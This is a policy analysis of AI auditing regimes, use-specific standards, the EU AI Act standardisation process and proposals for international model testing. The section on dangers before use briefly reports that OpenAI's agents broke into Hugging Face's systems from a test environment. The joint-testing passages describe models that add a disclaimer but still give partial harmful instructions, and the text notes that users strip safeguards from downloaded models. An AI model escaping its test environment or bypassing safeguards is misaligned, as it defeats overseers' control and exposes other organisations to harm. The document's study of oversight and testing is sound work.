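SB 813 became less ambitious as it went through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one version would have had a new commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The final law focuses on who is fit to be an IVO and lets applicants propose their own tests and measures. This approach is easier to agree on, and competent auditors are worth having. But two recognised IVOs could assess the same model by different methods and reach different verdicts.

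Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill early in 2027 if the study goes as planned.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the closest of these texts to what Brundage and colleagues propose. It would require two kinds of check:

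- **A yearly compliance audit**, much like the one in Illinois, for frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
- **Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO** for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months.

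The IVO would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't delay bad news or tone it down. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about the problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The bill also makes findings expire, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

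An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or its use inside the company, but only in an emergency. None of the state laws links an audit to a power like this. The bill provides fines for refusing an audit, access or a required report, but none specifically for rejecting a recommended repair. Later regulations might require such repairs.

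Because the fines accumulate daily, they would be far more serious than those in Illinois. A developer that refused an IVO access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The standard is the weakest part. The IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, let alone to weigh it against the benefits of faster medical research, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree. Each IVO would also propose its own tests when applying for a licence, which would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient IVO. To discourage leniency, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended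 adequate repairs that the developer didn't make.

Both Illinois and the federal bill use revenue to decide which companies to cover. That spares small firms, but it also exempts a developer that sells almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a company that doesn't prioritize selling access to its models. Such a company could build a very capable model and use it internally without having to undergo either audit.

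### Whom audits would protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, sees value in outside assessment. Its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes eight conditions for effective assessment, but warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

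An early version of SB 813 would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. A developer could have bought a certificate from a lenient auditor and used it against the people its product had hurt. Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

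Brundage and colleagues also warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone else worse off. But they want some protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems because one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless IVO could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. This protection would give AI auditors less to lose, which weakens one of the supporters' main arguments. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that auditors have a great deal to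 lose. A cap on damages for careless work might be a better compromise, because it would keep auditors in the market and still give them a financial reason to be thorough.

Supporters also answer that the alternative is to let companies judge themselves. Senator McNerney argues that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. Some developers have accepted state rules too. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed basing a national standard on the framework that California, New York and Illinois largely share. Similar rules across states are convenient for a company that operates in all of them, so the endorsement doesn't show whether the rules are strict or weak.

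An audit can also miss the main risks because assessors don't know how to measure them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to design an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers intend, or to predict how people will use a general-purpose system. Supporters can reply that many useful audit questions are simpler. An auditor doesn't need new science to find out whether a company ran the test it described, or whether an engineer's warning reached the board.

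The concern about neglected harms is harder to answer. Illinois and the federal bill define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants falls outside that definition, as does a chatbot that encourages one user after another to self-harm. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT thinks the law is too narrow to change what employers do. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine some of these harms. They accept that an audit of a developer can't establish how safely a hospital or an employer uses the model, and would add separate checks for high-risk uses.

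## The case for separate standards for each use of AI

The same model may summarise a hospital's patient records, assess a bank's loan applications and mark a school's essays, and its mistakes harm different people in different ways. Supporters of use-specific standards therefore want separate requirements and tests for each use. They often want each field's existing regulator to write them, since a medical regulator, for example, knows which mistakes injure patients. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that proposals for outside assessment cover systems ranging from simple ones with well-defined uses to complex ones with many possible uses and harms. A tester who knows how a system will be used can define much more precisely what counts as a mistake.

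### One model in a hospital and in a hiring department

The table applies the idea to a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records before consultations, and to an employer that uses the same model to screen job applicants. The figures are illustrative.

| | Summarising patient records | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | Share of summaries with a missing, wrong or invented fact that could change treatment | Share of qualified applicants rejected, and the gap in shortlisting rates between groups |
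| Test population | Records of the hospital's own patients, with long records as a separate group | Applications for the same kind of job, plus pairs that differ only in the name |
| Pass threshold | At most 0.5% in each group of patients | At most 10% of qualified applicants rejected; each group's rate at least 80% of the highest |
| Human check | A doctor compares the summary with the record | A recruiter reads a random sample of the rejected applications |
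| Monitoring after launch | Clinicians review 300 summaries a month | The employer compares shortlisting rates after every round |

A general benchmark might score a summary by how closely it matches a doctor's. That would penalise harmless clumsy wording and could give a good mark to a fluent summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. The hospital therefore counts only serious errors. Two clinicians separately compare each summary with the full record, and a third settles any disagreement. They count omissions separately from invented details, because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis in the summary can check the record, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for a missing allergy.

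The test records must resemble those of the patients the hospital treats. Suppose 90% of records are short and 10% are long, and the model makes serious errors in 0.2% of summaries of short records and 3% of summaries of long ones. The overall error rate is 0.48%, just within the 0.5% limit, but the rate for patients with long records, who are often the sickest, is six times the limit. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately.

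The right limit depends on how well doctors do without the model. A rate of 0.5% would be an improvement if hurried doctors make serious errors in 1% of their own summaries, but worse if they make them in only 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the model's true rate of serious errors is below 0.5%, the clinicians need to check about 600 summaries without finding one, or about 950 if they find one. At half an hour per summary for each of the two readers, 600 summaries take 600 hours, and the hospital needs a separate set for each group of patients.

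The hospital also has to test the doctors and the model together. If the model writes 1,000 summaries a day and 0.5% of them contain a serious error, doctors see five such errors daily. If they catch three, two may affect treatment. If months of good summaries make the doctors less careful and they catch only one, four may affect treatment, even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital can measure how many errors doctors catch by planting known ones in a supervised exercise.

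Monitoring can take months to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the clinicians who review 300 summaries a month raise an alarm when they find five serious errors. If the model's error rate stays at the 0.5% limit, they will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. But if the rate triples to 1.5%, they have only a 47% chance of raising the alarm in the first month and 85% within three months. The hospital therefore also needs an easy way for doctors to report errors, and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

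The employer has a different problem, because most of the people its tool harms never find out. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the model shortlists 200 men and 160 women. The women's rate is 80% of the men's, which is just enough to satisfy a rule of thumb that American agencies use to look for discrimination. But a tester who wants an 80% chance of telling a gap this size from luck needs about 1,450 applicants of each sex, so this hiring round is too small. The tester can add pairs of applications identical except for the name, which show more directly whether the name affects the result.

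A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would shortlist men and women at equal rates but reject most of the best candidates, so the employer also needs a limit on how many qualified people the tool turns away. Experienced recruiters have to decide who is qualified, without seeing the names or the model's choices, and their judgement may be biased too. The hospital has less trouble establishing the right answer, because an allergy is either in the record or not.

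The human check changes the most from one use to another. A doctor has both the record and the patient at hand, but the recruiters read 360 shortlisted applications and never open the other 1,640. Approving the shortlist wouldn't uncover any wrongly rejected applicants, so the recruiters also have to read some of the rejected applications. Even then, the employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

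Testing for bias may also require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly protects. The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this exception to employers and other organisations that use the systems, but they may use the data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

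### Britain's existing regulators

Britain gave responsibility for overseeing AI to its existing regulators. In July 2022 the government stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). It proposed shared principles for regulators to apply in their own fields, and asked them to focus on high risks and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. The regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital questions.

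This approach suits the hospital fairly well because Britain has a regulator for medicines and medical devices. It suits the employer less well because no single regulator oversees recruitment. One body enforces equality law and another enforces data protection law, and a biased hiring tool could concern both.

The government acknowledged some of these problems in its 2021 AI strategy, which listed inconsistent or contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of relying on separate regulators. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified a lack of AI expertise, poor coordination and limited resources. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, predicted in 2023 that the policy would amount to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and would fail completely where no regulator existed.

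That was harsh on regulators that can already ban products or impose fines. But an employer can't work out from a shared principle of fairness whether to accept a shortlisting ratio of 80% or 95%. Each regulator still has to turn the principles into standards, and because the government preferred guidance, regulators had little reason to write strict ones.

### How the EU writes its standards

The EU put its requirements into a single law, the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses in an annex. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The Act also covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

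The employer's screening tool is clearly on the list, but the hospital's summariser is harder to classify. It is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, or as a safety component of one. Under the 2026 amendments, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and its provider determines its purpose. Systems meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient don't qualify. A supplier that sells its summariser as a time-saver could therefore argue that it isn't a safety component, although a summary that omitted an allergy would be just as dangerous. The summariser might still be high-risk if regulators decided it was a medical device in its own right.

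The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the provider's system breaks the law has to prove it. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

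The Commission starts the process with a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. National standards bodies then put each draft out for public comment and vote on it, usually with a second vote on the final text. The Commission checks that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests are reproducible. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament and EU countries can object afterwards.

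#### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

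The survey doesn't settle the dispute. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and cautions that they may not be representative. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission's total also counts independent experts together with civil society, although part of the complaint is about consultants who don't disclose their clients.

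Industry has a legitimate role, because its engineers know how the systems work and its companies will have to apply the standards. The EU pays other groups to take part. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation. These grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, so large companies don't hold every important position.

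The Commission argues that it must keep preparatory documents confidential because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and because releasing drafts could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The German standards body DIN, for example, offers one draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The commercial argument gives some reason to withhold the drafts but very little reason to withhold who employs the experts, since nobody sells that information. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

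#### Why the standards are late

The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and a second one that August. The quality of the drafts caused part of the delay. When Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The need for agreement also slowed the work. The draft on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments in a consultation that ended in January 2026.

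By then CEN and CENELEC had taken exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the consultation would skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee would in that case keep any comments for the next version. This should save months, but if a trade union spotted a mistake during the consultation, it might be corrected only after companies had started using the standard.

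The committee has still made slow progress. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents and 35 in development, but by October 2026 only one of them, EN 18286 on quality management, gave companies a presumption of conformity. That standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Germans could comment on the draft risk management standard until 11 November, so the full set of standards is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

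EN 18286 wouldn't give the hospital or the employer a pass mark either. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector", and it covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. The drafts on accuracy, bias and human oversight are more relevant, but ETUC describes them as also applying to AI systems in general. So although the EU lists high-risk uses one by one, it is mostly writing common standards for all of them. Providers will probably have to choose many of the limits themselves. One exception in development is an international project on bias in healthcare, which would cover how health organisations buy, introduce and monitor AI.

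#### The new deadlines

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, also blames delays in setting up national authorities and systems for checking compliance. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed uses, such as hiring, instead of 2 August 2026.
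- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission first proposed tying the rules' start date to the availability of standards. Fixed dates are better for patients and job applicants, because a slow committee can't by itself postpone the rules again. But applicants still have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, largely because a private committee didn't finish its work.

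### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework add

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certificate covers a company's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work. The certifier doesn't measure how a model behaves. A supplier could hold the certificate even if its summariser missed one allergy in twenty, as long as the supplier followed its procedures for finding and handling errors. The certificate would still be somewhat useful to a hospital, because a supplier with a working complaints process is more likely to fix the fault.

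The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 as proof that a provider meets the AI Act's quality management rule, but decided that the standard's concept of risk and overall aims differed too much from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally define risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A biased hiring tool might pose little risk to the company that sells it, especially if rejected applicants never learn why. EN 18286 follows the Act's aims, but it is also a standard for managing an organisation. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the Act's obligations.

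The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations use it to identify who could be harmed in a particular setting, choose ways to measure the risks, decide what to do about them, and make someone responsible for each step. NIST calls these four functions map, measure, manage and govern.

Profiles adapt the framework to a sector, a use or a type of technology. NIST's July 2024 profile, for example, covers generative AI across many sectors. A hiring profile could advise employers to compare shortlisting rates and read some of the rejected applications, while a hospital profile could advise clinicians to count omissions separately. That would save each organisation from working out its own measures. Because the framework is voluntary, however, organisations don't have to run the tests a profile suggests or act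 on the results.

### Gaps, repeated costs and dangers before use

A standard for a particular use protects people only if its definition of that use covers what people actually do. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot creates the same danger as the hospital's summariser, but no supplier has offered the chatbot as a medical product. New York City's hiring audit law may have a similar gap. A regulator can widen a definition once it notices a gap, but some people may have been harmed by then.

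Separate standards can also make companies pay several times for the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a model costs $300,000 to $600,000. If ten suppliers build products on one model and each pays for such an audit, together they would spend $3 million to $6 million to learn much the same thing. In the EU, a company may also have to satisfy both the AI Act and the law on its product. The 2026 amendments let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well, which should remove some duplication.

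A more serious objection is that some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use. A standard for hospitals or employers would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and it would not stop thieves from copying a model's files. Regulators could write excellent rules for every industry and still leave nobody responsible for these risks.

Britain and the EU both came to accept that they needed more than separate standards for each use. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act, and the final law also covers the most powerful models as possible sources of systemic risk. In February 2024 the British government said it expected that all countries would eventually want binding rules for highly capable general-purpose systems. The Labour Party promised such rules before winning the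 election that July, but by September 2026 the AI Security Institute still couldn't require a developer to hand over a model. Ritchie and colleagues recommend an updated discrimination law and a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

The EU also lacks technical standards for these models like those it wants for high-risk uses. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any and had instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

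Supporters of use-specific standards can accept all of this, because checks on a model and checks on its use measure different things. A test of a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether it overlooks allergies in long medical records, and 600 perfect summaries are no evidence that it can't break into a network. The objection is sound against a government that relies only on sector rules, as Britain largely has, but a general model test still can't replace the hospital's own.

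Combining the two kinds of check can also save suppliers money. If an outside auditor examined the model once and the developer passed the results to all ten suppliers, each supplier would need to pay only for tests of its own product.

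## The case for an international testing body or shared test results

Governments could save money in the same way as those suppliers, by sharing one test of each model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models across much of the world, and most of the governments in those markets have nobody who could test one. If one agency needs about 145 specialists to keep up with the main developers, ten countries that each did all the testing themselves would need 1,450.

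A common test would also give developers less reason to avoid countries whose tests they dislike. A company can now launch elsewhere first or move its research, and a government that fears losing the business may relax its rules. The company would gain little by moving if every country with a large market required the same test.

Supporters of this view propose three designs: cooperation between national institutes, mutual recognition of audits, and a testing body created by treaty.

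### Cooperation between national institutes

National institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American institute's name.

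Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial of a single model, in November 2024. According to NIST, they used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, so that members could compare approaches. The first lesson the network drew was that "small methodological differences can have a large impact".

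Such differences can decide whether a model passes. Suppose two institutes send a model the same 200 harmful requests and require it to refuse 90% of them. The model refuses 176 outright and responds to ten others with a warning followed by part of the forbidden instructions. An institute that counts those ten responses as refusals gets 93% and passes the model, while one that doesn't gets 88% and fails it.

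The second joint test, in February 2025, examined safeguards in languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that in Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions. The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its work on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later joint test and found none.

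In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and agreed on eight general points, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use;
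- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open: whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what they should test first when money is short, which findings they should keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than a model. The first matters most for a common pass mark, because without some account of how a high-scoring model could cause harm, testers have no good reason to set the limit at one score instead of another.

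In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its advice on comparing models addresses the problem from the first joint test. Evaluators should always score answers by the same rules, but they may word questions differently for each model if they want to see its best performance.

The guidance covers tests that software can grade, most of which measure ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, how to interpret results, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, such as a trial in which untrained people try to break into a network with a model's help. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round.

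Institutes can cooperate in this way without a treaty, and the joint tests revealed faults in the testers' own methods that an institute working alone could have missed. But the members have not agreed to accept one another's results or to act on a bad result, and most of them still need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

### Accepting another country's audit

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an audit by another country's accredited auditor and doesn't require its own. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, from a coalition of companies and non-profits, asks governments to establish a process for this but doesn't describe one. If Canada and Japan wanted to recognise each other's audits, they would probably have to take five steps:

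1. **Compare the requirements.** The two governments work out which risks both of their laws cover. An audit of hacking risks can't replace a check on whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.
2. **Agree on methods and access.** Auditors in both countries need the same scoring rules and the same minimum access.
3. **Check the supervisors.** Each country's accreditation body examines how the other selects, inspects and removes auditors.
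4. **Try it out.** Auditors from both countries examine the same model separately and compare their findings. If they can't explain a difference, they return to the second step.
5. **Sign an agreement.** It states which reports count, who may read the confidential parts, how quickly each side must warn the other when a finding lapses, and how either can withdraw.

Countries can rely on the same test results without imposing the same penalties. If a model fails, Canada could ban it while Japan only publishes the result.

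Existing laws would fail at the first two steps. The EU could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that a company kept its own rules, but not that those rules were strict enough. Illinois officials would have only a redacted report to pass on. California's recognised auditors may not even use the same method.

If countries accepted each other's audits without matching their standards, developers would have more reason to seek out the most lenient audit. Today a lenient audit in one country helps a developer only in that country. If twenty countries accepted each other's audits, a developer could use an audit from the most lenient country in all twenty.

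### A body created by treaty

A treaty could give one body inspectors, a budget and the right to examine models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a threshold based on the computing power a developer uses. Developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. The rule would also cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. The body would have to revise the threshold regularly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

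Some developers also want an international organisation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that, after a similar statement from Anthropic, OpenAI called for one that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed.

Governments would be harder to persuade. In early September 2026, all G20 members backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia supported it. Cooperation between existing institutes fits the accord quite well, but a new international inspectorate would be close to the opposite of what these governments endorsed.

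### The proposals of autumn 2026

The European Commission and more than 20 countries nevertheless asked for stronger oversight later that month by signing the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway led. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. More specific proposals came over the next ten weeks.

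On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions, like the UN's convention on climate change. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called for rigorous testing before deployment and said the world might need an institution to set common technical standards. He gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. They are very different models, because the ITU agrees technical standards while the IAEA also sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

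On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial system for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would agree on incident categories and what to share, then find a secure way to exchange reports, including those of near misses. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong took the idea from aviation and wants to learn from the trial before considering a wider system.

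**The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** followed on 9 November, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. The list stayed open to new signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI.

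The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of testing tools and results, and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents. The developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing what it already does. The text sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also sets no shared risk limits, and that the French group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

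UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The suggested starting point was agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

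Britain proposed its Manchester Compact on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

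| Proposal | Tester | Standard | Payer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's UN convention | None; perhaps a new institution | None yet | None | None |
| Singapore's incident reports | None, since it would collect reports | Incident categories, still to be agreed | None | None |
| Paris Call | "Qualified independent evaluators", unnamed | Common framework, still to be written | None | None |
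| UN Secretary-General's framework | Independent oversight, no body named | Testing regime, still to be agreed | None | None |
| Manchester Compact | "Independent experts", unnamed | Details due from AISI before the G20 meets in Miami | None | None |

All five proposals lack a funder and a penalty for noncompliance. That is normal for early proposals, and Guterres did set a deadline. The British plan is the most developed because an existing institute has to produce something for governments to discuss. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so it could become the compact's main tester without anyone creating a new body.

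Britain's plan still depends on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both are in the G20 and supported the September accord against new regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the government also waits for that law to give AISI its powers, developers will be able to refuse AISI's tests throughout the negotiations.

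### Models that anyone can download

Any institute with enough computing power can test a downloadable model without asking the developer or its government. The network's members could divide the languages and risks among themselves and combine the results. Controlling such a model is much harder than testing it. Users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, so testers have to measure what the model can do without safeguards. The developer can't recall those copies, even if the test results are alarming.

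The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards. But the developers promise only to be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. Mutual recognition of audits has a similar limit, because an audit covers one version of a model and a user can change the model soon afterwards. To prevent the harm, someone has to test the model before its developer publishes it and have the power to stop publication. A treaty body could have that power, and so could a national regulator in the developer's own country.

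Shared results would still help with open models, which nobody can stop. These models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability, so the institutes that test closed models could warn countries with no testers of their own about what open models may soon be able to do.

### Countries that refuse inspectors

A developer in a country that refuses inspectors may still want to sell abroad. Other governments can test its product as any customer would and keep it off their markets until the developer accepts a full audit. Mutual recognition would strengthen this threat of exclusion, because a developer that refused one audit could lose access to every country in the scheme. But the threat has little effect on a model the developer never sells, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

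The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several ways to check what developers are doing. Software could keep records that are hard to falsify, hardware could confirm how developers use it, and laws could protect employees who report their employer's false claims. A government that refuses inspectors would probably refuse to install the software too, although chip makers could build checks into their products before exporting them. Whistleblowers don't need the government's permission, but they take a great risk in such a country, and nobody can rely on them for regular evidence.

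A treaty doesn't solve the problem either, since a state can decline to join or leave. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Treaty members could withhold chips or trade from a country that refused to take part, but this would work least well against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

The country that refuses may also be an ally, as Britain found in September when the White House tried to delay AISI's access to American models. China is outside the network and is likely to stay there while American officials consider it part of their job to "counter authoritarian influence", in the words of NIST.

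A reluctant government is probably more willing to share incident reports than to admit inspectors, because it can decide what to send. That also makes the reports weaker evidence. The UN paper warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

### Rules without the means to test

Poorer countries also worry that they will receive rules and test results from abroad without being able to test anything themselves. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres also spoke of countries' unequal ability to deal with the dangers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models, with governments, businesses and philanthropies working together to provide access.

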